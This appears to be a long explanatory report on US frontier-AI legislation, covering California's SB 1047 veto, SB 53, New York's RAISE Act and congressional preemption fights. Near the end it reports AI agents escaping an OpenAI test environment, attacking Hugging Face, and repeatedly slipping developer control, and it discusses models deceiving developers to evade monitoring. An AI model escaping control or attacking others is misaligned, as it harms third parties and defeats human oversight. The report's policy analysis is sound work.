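Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He told the state Senate that his main objection was to regulating models by their size and cost (Newsom 2024). He wrote that smaller, specialized models might become equally dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

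Newsom wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI was developing and that could keep pace with it. But he accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted," and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Lofgren and the business groups wanted to leave the matter to the federal government, but Newsom thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing.

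In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Alexander doubted that anyone wanted a bill that imposed duties on smaller models, since opponents had spent months demanding guarantees that small developers would be exempt.

A kinder reading is that Newsom preferred to regulate what people do with AI. Under that approach, a company that builds a legal assistant on another firm's large model would be responsible for the assistant's bad advice. This suits hiring, medicine and law, but it does little about someone who uses a model to attack a power grid, because such an attack is already illegal. The bill therefore put duties on the developer. A state can have both kinds of rule, and supporters had said that other bills could deal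 with other risks.

Newsom also wrote that the bill would create a board "to oversee the development of these models." In the final text, the board had the narrower job of approving regulations that another agency wrote.

His spokesperson, Bob Salladay, told White and Korte that the governor rejected the "friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry." "It's not a binary choice," he said, because California could protect the public and foster innovation at the same time. Gandhi made nearly the same point in response to the veto, writing that people did not have to choose between safety and innovation, but the two sides disagreed about whether the bill served both.

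The governor's office pointed to 17 other AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days as evidence of balance. The list in its announcement, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), has 18 entries, and MultiState also counted 18 in *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. Some of the bills require developers to publish information about their training data, make large AI providers help people identify AI-generated content, or protect performers from unauthorized digital copies. Others cover election deepfakes, sexual images and health insurers' use of AI.

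Most of these laws concern present harms, so Newsom did more that month for the concerns of AI ethics than for those of AI safety. But one of them, SB 896, ordered the state's emergency office to study AI threats to critical infrastructure, including mass-casualty events. And the main bill against AI discrimination, which was not about catastrophic risk, had already failed in the legislature. KQED reported that nearly 100 companies opposed it, including the insurer Blue Shield of California and the drug company Pfizer.

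### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Most of the bill's supporters blamed the industry for the veto. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributes it to AI companies' desire to avoid liability for harm. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blamed a "deep pocketed tech industry."

Newsom had links to the technology industry. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Ron Conway, each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall, the Los Angeles Times reported. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, according to a Fast Company report that Lovely cites. Lovely added that Y Combinator had hired its first California lobbyist, who also had close ties to the governor. Newsom said that his decision on a bill like this depended on how persuasive "the last person on the call was," which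 suggests that access mattered.

But opposition from technology companies was not enough on its own to make the governor veto a bill. In the month he vetoed SB 1047, he signed a bill restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the opposition of two trade groups whose members or allies include the largest technology companies. In 2022 he signed a children's online privacy law that one of those groups then challenged in court. SB 1047, however, concerned a newer product that he thought important to the state's future.

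Lofgren's letter and Pelosi's statement gave the governor another reason for a veto, since he could reject a Democratic bill without looking like the only Democrat against it. Lovely added up the donations to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna from their largest career contributors and found that about $4.2 million, nearly half the total, came from AI companies, AI investors and other software companies in groups that opposed the bill. Representatives of Silicon Valley would receive technology money whatever they thought of SB 1047, so the figures do not show that the donations bought their opposition. White and Korte reported that many people thought Pelosi wanted to weaken Wiener, who was likely to compete with her daughter for Pelosi's House seat.

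The leaders had limited influence on the legislature. Before a key vote, Lofgren personally urged state legislators to reject the bill, but about three quarters of Assembly Democrats voted for it. A governor with national ambitions may have had more reason than the legislators to listen to Pelosi.

Newsom's caution could explain the veto even if he was doing no one a favor. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told KQED that few people in Sacramento could predict the bill's effects. With so many people in the industry calling it dangerous, a veto may have looked like the safer choice. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, described Newsom as "quite risk-averse" and noted how much of the state's income tax depends on the industry. Weeks earlier, Newsom had said that signing the wrong bills over a few years could seriously damage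 California's competitiveness.

Newsom vetoed a driverless truck bill the same weekend he vetoed SB 1047. The Teamsters-backed bill would have required a human operator in heavy trucks, and this was the second year running that he had vetoed it. He again refused to choose between workers and technology, calling the choice a "false binary." He was therefore willing to veto a popular technology bill even when the debate did not involve doomers or extinction.

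The truck veto also bears on whether defects in SB 1047 were the decisive reason for its veto. Newsom wrote that his office had offered "multiple rounds of suggested amendments" to the truck bill's backers, according to Courthouse News. Wiener said that the governor's office had not engaged with him on SB 1047 while it was before the legislature, when he could still have changed the text and would have welcomed criticism. If Wiener's account is right, Newsom did not try to fix the bill's faults before citing them as reasons to veto it.

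The bill had real defects, including the vague category of "other grave harms" and the muddled definition of fine-tuned copies. Newsom mentioned neither. He objected to its focus on large models, which was central to the bill. That objection looks weaker in hindsight, because a year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which also left out small specialized models and which the California Governor's Office (2025) described as placing "commonsense guardrails" on frontier AI. However, SB 53 required less of developers and drew on a report by experts Newsom had chosen, so signing it was consistent with his stated wish for evidence-based rules.

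There is little direct evidence that the doomer label persuaded Newsom. He accepted that catastrophic risks were real, and he did not repeat the claims about jail, start-ups or open-source software. But framing could have influenced him indirectly. If founders and members of Congress believed those claims, they opposed the bill more loudly than its text justified, giving a cautious governor more to fear. Kohler and Klaus observe that people often presented the bill as a trade-off between innovation and regulation. Newsom's worry about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" fits that argument better than it fits any dispute about extinction.

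The record shows that the bill did not fail for lack of votes or because of Republican control, and that Newsom did not say Congress alone should act. It is much harder to separate the effect of lobbying from that of his own caution, because donors, party leaders and the state budget all gave him reasons to veto the bill, and he had admired the technology industry long before it was introduced. Together, these factors would probably have been enough for a veto even without the "doomer" label.

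## The laws that passed: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that outside experts would help the state develop guardrails for frontier models. A year later, on September 29, 2025, he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this made California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. In December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In both states, the legislature had first passed a tougher bill than the governor would accept.

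### The governor's working group

Newsom's experts became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, previously one of the best-known critics of SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice and head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that the group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on June 17. The group did not endorse any bill.

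Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, but AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models. The group pointed to tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about the dangers of smoking. Under the "trust but verify" approach it proposed, companies would design their own safety practices, because they had the expertise, but would have to disclose them, and outsiders would need ways to check the disclosures. The group recommended independent evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. It also advised legislators not to rely on training computation alone when deciding which models to cover, which was close to Newsom's complaint about SB 1047.

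*Trust but Verify* (2026), by a team led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, explains the dilemma behind this approach. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to produce evidence lets legislators act early without committing to a technical standard. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described SB 53 in much the same way soon after Newsom signed it. The argument depends on companies disclosing accurately and on someone acting on what they disclose.

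The group's proposals resembled those made in 2024 by Anthropic and by Arnold and Toner. But Newsom had chosen this group himself, and one of its leaders was a prominent critic of the vetoed bill.

### How SB 53 grew

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025. The early version protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Both ideas came from SB 1047, in which they had drawn much less opposition than that bill's duties on developers. One Senate committee approved SB 53 13–0, with three Republicans voting yes, according to the roll calls in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The full Senate passed it on May 28.

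On July 9, three weeks after the working group's final report, Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 to add duties for the largest developers. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credited the governor's experts for the new provisions. Legislators softened the bill again in early September by removing a requirement for independent audits. Winshell (2025), in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

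The Assembly passed SB 53 on September 12 with 59 yes votes, 11 more than the stricter SB 1047 had received. At least two Republicans, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, voted for it. The Senate approved the final text 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Its vote for SB 1047 had been almost the same, 30–9. Both chambers had also passed SB 1047, so the decisive change was in the governor's position.

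An analysis published by the California Legislature (2025) lists three sponsors for the bill. Economic Security California Action and Encode (formerly Encode Justice) had also sponsored SB 1047, while the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit, took the place of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The group most closely tied to the extinction statement was therefore no longer a formal sponsor, but there is no evidence that Wiener arranged this for appearances.

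The companies' positions changed more. Anthropic, which had never fully endorsed SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Meta had opposed SB 1047 but called SB 53 a positive step. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed federal testing agreements or the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, counts OpenAI among the bill's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet also opposed the bill. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups, but he objected to states taking the lead and to regulating how companies develop AI.

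### What SB 53 requires

The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, assigns duties based on training compute and revenue. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

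Suppose the company planning a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which would have faced many obligations under SB 1047, had $600 million in revenue last year. Under SB 53, it must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it uses, how it protects the model from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. It must review the framework every year and give reasons for any significant change. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

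If the same company had $400 million in revenue, it would not need a framework. It would still have to publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The revenue test spares small businesses and universities, but a lab with billions from investors and little revenue could train the most capable model in the world and have only these lighter duties.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. SB 1047's list of harms did not name evading control as a separate danger, although many safety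 researchers fear it most.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no standards for these disclosures. A company with a weak framework can comply with the bill as long as it follows that framework. Because the bill legally binds a company to its own promises, a precise promise is riskier than a vague one.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognizes only four kinds of incident:

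- theft of, or tampering with, a model that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed whom its whistleblower rules protect. The new protections cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a dangerous flaw has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

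Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 17 hours. However, the attorney general can sue before anyone is hurt.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Dropped** | | |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | None |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
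| Legal duty of reasonable care, with damages for harm | Yes | None |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None, but the framework must describe any use of outside evaluators |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | None |
| **Kept, with changes** | | |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties limited to developers with over $500 million in revenue |
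| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the relevant risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned |
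| **New** | | |
| Public report with each new frontier model | None | Required |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | None | Required |

For the company in the example, the maximum first fine fell from $15 million to $1 million. The company also no longer had a duty to take reasonable care, which would have let a court decide whether its precautions were good enough. SB 53 leaves that judgment to the company and requires it to be open about the result. The working group's slogan was "trust but verify," but the law relies much more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that nobody systematically checks whether companies do what they promise, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

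### New York rewrites a bill it had already passed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with large bipartisan majorities. Two Democrats sponsored it, state senator Andrew Gounardes and assemblymember Alex Bores. Bores later ran for Congress, and AI industry donors spent heavily to defeat him. The June version resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and it prohibited them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

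Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19 in exchange for a promise from legislative leaders to pass agreed changes the next year. New York governors often make such deals, and the changes are called chapter amendments. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The legislature passed the amendments in early 2026, and she signed them on March 27. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

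| Subject | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | Compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Same |
| Safety document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Nearly the same |
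| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Faster |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Same for a first violation |
| Regulator | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules | Stronger |
| Disclosure of the developer's owners | None | Required | New |

The thresholds, the safety document, the lower first fine and the removal of the release ban brought New York's law closer to California's. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) identifies incident response, ownership disclosure, penalties and oversight as the main remaining differences. New York's new office, which has the power to write rules, goes beyond SB 53. California legislators had removed a dedicated regulator from SB 1047.

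Chapter amendments help explain why the same disagreement between a governor and a legislature led to an amended law in New York and a veto in California, which then needed a second attempt. Hochul could say what she wanted changed and sign the bill in the same month. In California, a governor who receives a bill after the legislature has adjourned can only sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Newsom could have negotiated earlier, but by Wiener's account he did not.

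SB 53 also influenced Illinois, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts as the third state to enact a law of this kind, after California and New York. All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures, so the spread of these laws is little evidence of whether they appeal to Republicans.

### Why the governors signed

The simplest explanation is that the new laws required less. Newsom signed SB 53 after legislators dropped the shutdown duty, the release ban and the liability for harm. Hochul also insisted on removing the RAISE Act's release ban and cutting its fines. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the result "narrower and less punitive" than the June version. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough." His objection to regulating models by size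 does not explain the difference, because SB 53 also regulates them by size and its revenue test leaves out even more developers.

Business associations opposed SB 53 as they had opposed SB 1047, even though it was less demanding, because they objected to any state rules on AI safety. The companies that would have to comply were less united than before. The main developers already published frameworks like the ones SB 53 required, so the law required little new work from them and made their competitors publish frameworks too.

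A second explanation is that supporters stopped talking about catastrophe and started talking about transparency. SB 53's full name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and press accounts emphasized the contrast. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* describes a move from "prove your AI won't destroy the world" to showing the state one's homework. That description is unfair to SB 1047, which required only reasonable care, but it shows how some people saw the earlier bill a year later.

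Wiener kept the catastrophic language, though, and he would have had good reason to remove it if it had been the obstacle. "Catastrophic risk" is the central term in SB 53, and its definition includes a model evading human control. The word "transparency" also described a real change in the duties, from taking care to disclosing. If Wiener's two bills had imposed the same duties under different names, Newsom's signature would be good evidence that the label mattered. But the reframing and the concessions came at the same time, and the concessions were large enough to explain Newsom's decision.

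The working group may have mattered more than the vocabulary. It let Newsom sign a bill based on his own experts' advice, and it put the ideas of a critic of SB 1047 into a law by that bill's sponsor. This changed whose proposal it appeared to be, which is different from changing what it appeared to be about.

The threat of federal preemption affected the two states differently. It eased on July 1, 2025, when the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Wiener expanded SB 53 eight days later. Congress still had not passed its own rules, and Newsom had written in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified in that case. When he signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, which would have made less sense if he expected Congress to cancel it soon. The law also lets the state accept reports made under an equivalent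 federal system, so legislators planned for a federal standard without waiting for one.

The threat of federal preemption was more immediate in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that Hochul signed the act eight days after President Trump, partly to prevent "50 discordant State ones," ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. A law that closely matched California's was easier to defend against that complaint. But the legislature had passed the RAISE Act six months before the order, so preemption cannot explain why the bill reached her desk. It better explains why she wanted California's text instead of some other compromise. States still disagreed about key definitions and scope in mid-2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which warns that such details have often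 held up legislation.

### The camps and the new law

Both camps cared more about SB 53 than its duties seemed to warrant. In October 2025, less than a month after Newsom signed it, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors faster technological progress, published a commentary titled *Turning a Blind Eye*. It argued that AI policy was "negatively polarizing" along accelerationist and "safetyist" lines. Negative polarization means that people take positions mainly because they dislike whoever holds the opposite one.

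The writer claims that each camp watched the other's symbols. Safety advocates obsessed over the super PACs that accelerationists were setting up, while accelerationists worried about SB 53, which the writer considered mostly harmless and in many ways good. The "protectors of the status quo," who the writer thinks usually drive politics, carried on with little attention from either camp.

This is one commentator's impression, offered without examples of the people who kept working unnoticed. California's main bill against AI discrimination fits the description well, since it failed in 2024 after established companies opposed it, while the public argued about SB 1047. The claim about accelerationists also has some support, because SB 53 places no duties on a start-up with little revenue and no frontier model.

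But each camp also had sensible reasons to worry. A super PAC can unseat legislators who write AI bills, so safety advocates were right to watch it. Accelerationists could expect a weak first law to lead to a stronger one, as happened in 2026.

### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic had published its framework the month before, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May. OpenAI promised to assess each new model and place it in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

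By September OpenAI had released a GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said it was "confident" that it complied, and said the newer document explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements.

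The dispute tests the law's main mechanism. The state never told OpenAI to use risk tiers, so if OpenAI broke the law, it did so by breaking its own promise. At the maximum penalty, three violations would cost it $3 million. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, so the Midas Project cannot sue if he decides not to.

A far more serious event showed how little the law's incident rules cover. In July 2026, AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an OpenAI testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it did not know until Hugging Face told it.

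State officials said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition of a reportable incident is aimed at catastrophes and doesn't clearly cover near misses. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far less than $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, could have applied only if the agents' behavior was deceptive and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

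Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because it covered dangerous actions a model took without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. It might not have prevented the attack. It required developers to be able to shut their models down, but a company that does not know its agents have escaped has no reason to do so.

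The number of incidents companies have reported is not public. The law keeps the reports confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027.

In August 2026, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company's own behavior had exposed gaps in the law.

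Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the start of October. OpenAI had by then notified 100 outside organizations about misbehaving models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He asked the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous.

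The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. These laws let the state argue that OpenAI endangered the public and misled it about safety, without having to show that the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

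Bonta also rejected the language of the camps. He said stories about the attack had evoked "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems," and he blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. The central fear in AI safety is that machines will escape human control, but Bonta described the event much as people in AI ethics would, as the act of a company that should answer for it.

In September Newsom also signed two laws on auditing AI companies. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a mandatory registry of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit. On September 18 he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked agencies and experts to study mandatory verification and emergency shutdowns. *Newsom orders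 new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that he was reviving the "kill switch" idea from the bill he had vetoed, but the order did not itself require one (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

The state published its recommendations on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists them as safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The advisers included Alondra Nelson, who in 2023 had called for attention to both present and future harms. Several of these ideas go beyond SB 1047, which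 did not let the state itself order an emergency shutdown and set no limits on AI research.

Newsom's change of mind is hard to attribute to framing. His office now warns openly about catastrophe and loss of control, the language that SB 53 had supposedly left behind. In between, agents had escaped and attacked other companies. Politics may also have contributed to the change, since he used the announcement to attack Trump for leaving AI companies to regulate themselves.

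The recommendations are not law. Moses points out that most California bills take effect the following January, and that an urgent bill needs a two-thirds vote. Binding standards would also face federal opposition, since a Justice Department task force set up to challenge state AI laws is targeting California's, among others. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any bill based on the recommendations.

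## The fight in Congress over blocking state AI laws, 2025–2026

Before Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, Republicans in Congress had tried to impose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Over the next year and a half, Republican leaders and the White House tried again to block these laws through a defense bill and an executive order. Meanwhile, a few members of both parties drafted bills to replace some state laws with federal safety rules. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Doomers and accelerationists both took part, but the dispute was mainly about whether Washington or the states should govern AI, and it divided Republicans, Democrats and AI safety organizations.

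### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending package at the center of President Trump's agenda. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing their own laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The exceptions were mainly for laws that made AI easier to use and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The moratorium would have suspended rules on hiring software and deepfakes as well as frontier models, without setting federal rules to replace them.

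The House passed the package by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no because of it, a switch that would have defeated the package.

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and they had only 53 seats. A budget bill passed under a procedure called reconciliation needs only a majority, but every provision in it must affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium so that a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million broadband fund. Senators disagreed about whether the wording also put about $42 billion in older broadband grants at risk.

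Opponents needed only a majority to strike the provision, so four Republicans would be enough if every Democrat voted to remove it. Cruz bargained with one of the Republicans most likely to defect, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law in 2024 protecting musicians' voices from AI imitation. On June 29 the two agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. But the exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said companies would use this phrase to challenge the laws the deal was supposed to protect.

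Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in offering an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted it 99–1 early on July 1, during an all-night series of votes. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

The vote exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption, because the moratorium they rejected gave the public nothing in return. Even Cruz, who wrote the provision, voted to remove it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, it was almost certain to fail, and no senator gained anything by defending a measure that child-safety groups disliked. In the fall of 2026, Cruz was still arguing for a federal standard that would override state laws.

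### Who opposed the moratorium

Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri saw the moratorium as a favor to technology companies they already distrusted. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected to losing their states' authority. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress in May to oppose it. Child-safety groups feared it would block state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes, and Democrats worked with unions and civil rights groups that wanted those laws and many others.

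Some members of the safety camp also opposed the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt and asked Congress for a federal transparency standard. But the coalition did not depend on people who worried about extinction, since Blackburn wanted to protect musicians and children and the governors wanted to protect their own powers.

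The supporters of blocking state AI laws looked more like a camp than their opponents, who shared little except a wish to keep those laws. Accelerationists were mostly among the supporters, who included Andreessen Horowitz and other technology investors and companies, many of which had opposed SB 1047. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, described the dispute in terms of camps in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy."

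Members of Congress more often used a different binary framing. In September 2025, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on whether the country should have "a nationwide strategy or Californication." Its Republican leaders put that choice in the title of the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026). The phrase turned a question about AI companies into one about a Democratic state, which should have helped Republicans stay united. But it offered little to a governor of a Republican state, such as Arkansas or Utah, who wanted to keep that state's own laws.

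Framing the dispute as national rules against state rules can also hide what people want the rules to do. Lofgren and other California Democrats had argued against SB 1047 partly because they preferred federal action, at a time when Biden was president and California was about to regulate. Republicans, who usually defend state authority, sought federal control when states were regulating. Many participants' views on which government should act depended on what they expected it to do.

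### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, and Trump publicly asked for a single federal standard. In a letter to the leaders of both parties, released on November 26, House members expressed "strong opposition" to putting a "sweeping moratorium" in the bill (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025).

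The defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass it without Democrats. The leaders left the moratorium out in early December. Neither chamber voted on the moratorium, so there is no record of how many Republicans would have followed Trump. His support for preemption was a clear party cue, but it was not enough to get the language into a bill that was almost certain to pass.

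On December 11, Trump issued an executive order instead. Because only the Constitution, Congress and agencies using powers from Congress can override state laws, the order relied on lawsuits and money. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband funds. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider actions that might override state laws.

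In the order, Trump criticized one state law by name, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to produce false results. Algorithmic discrimination is a central concern of AI ethics and has nothing to do with extinction. If the order had been aimed mainly at doomers, SB 53 would have been the obvious law to name.

The order also told White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or the states' own purchases of AI. The White House thus accepted the child safety exemption that Cruz had offered Blackburn in June. The administration published its recommendations to Congress on March 20, 2026, and again asked for federal preemption, according to AI Law Wiki's *GUARDRAILS Act Repeal AI Moratorium 2026* (2026). The recommendations had no legal force.

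Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, said in a statement published by ALXnow that Trump's December order was bypassing opposition "in both chambers." Beyer also said he was exploring a response with members of both parties. The bill he introduced in March, the GUARDRAILS Act, would repeal the order and bar agencies from spending money on it. All five members named in his office's *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation* were Democrats. Republicans who had helped defeat the moratorium were apparently less willing to attack Trump's order. That fits research on party cues, although few members of a majority party sign on to the minority's bills in any case.

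### Bills that offered federal rules in exchange

After two failures, supporters of preemption began to offer something in return, but they disagreed about what it should be.

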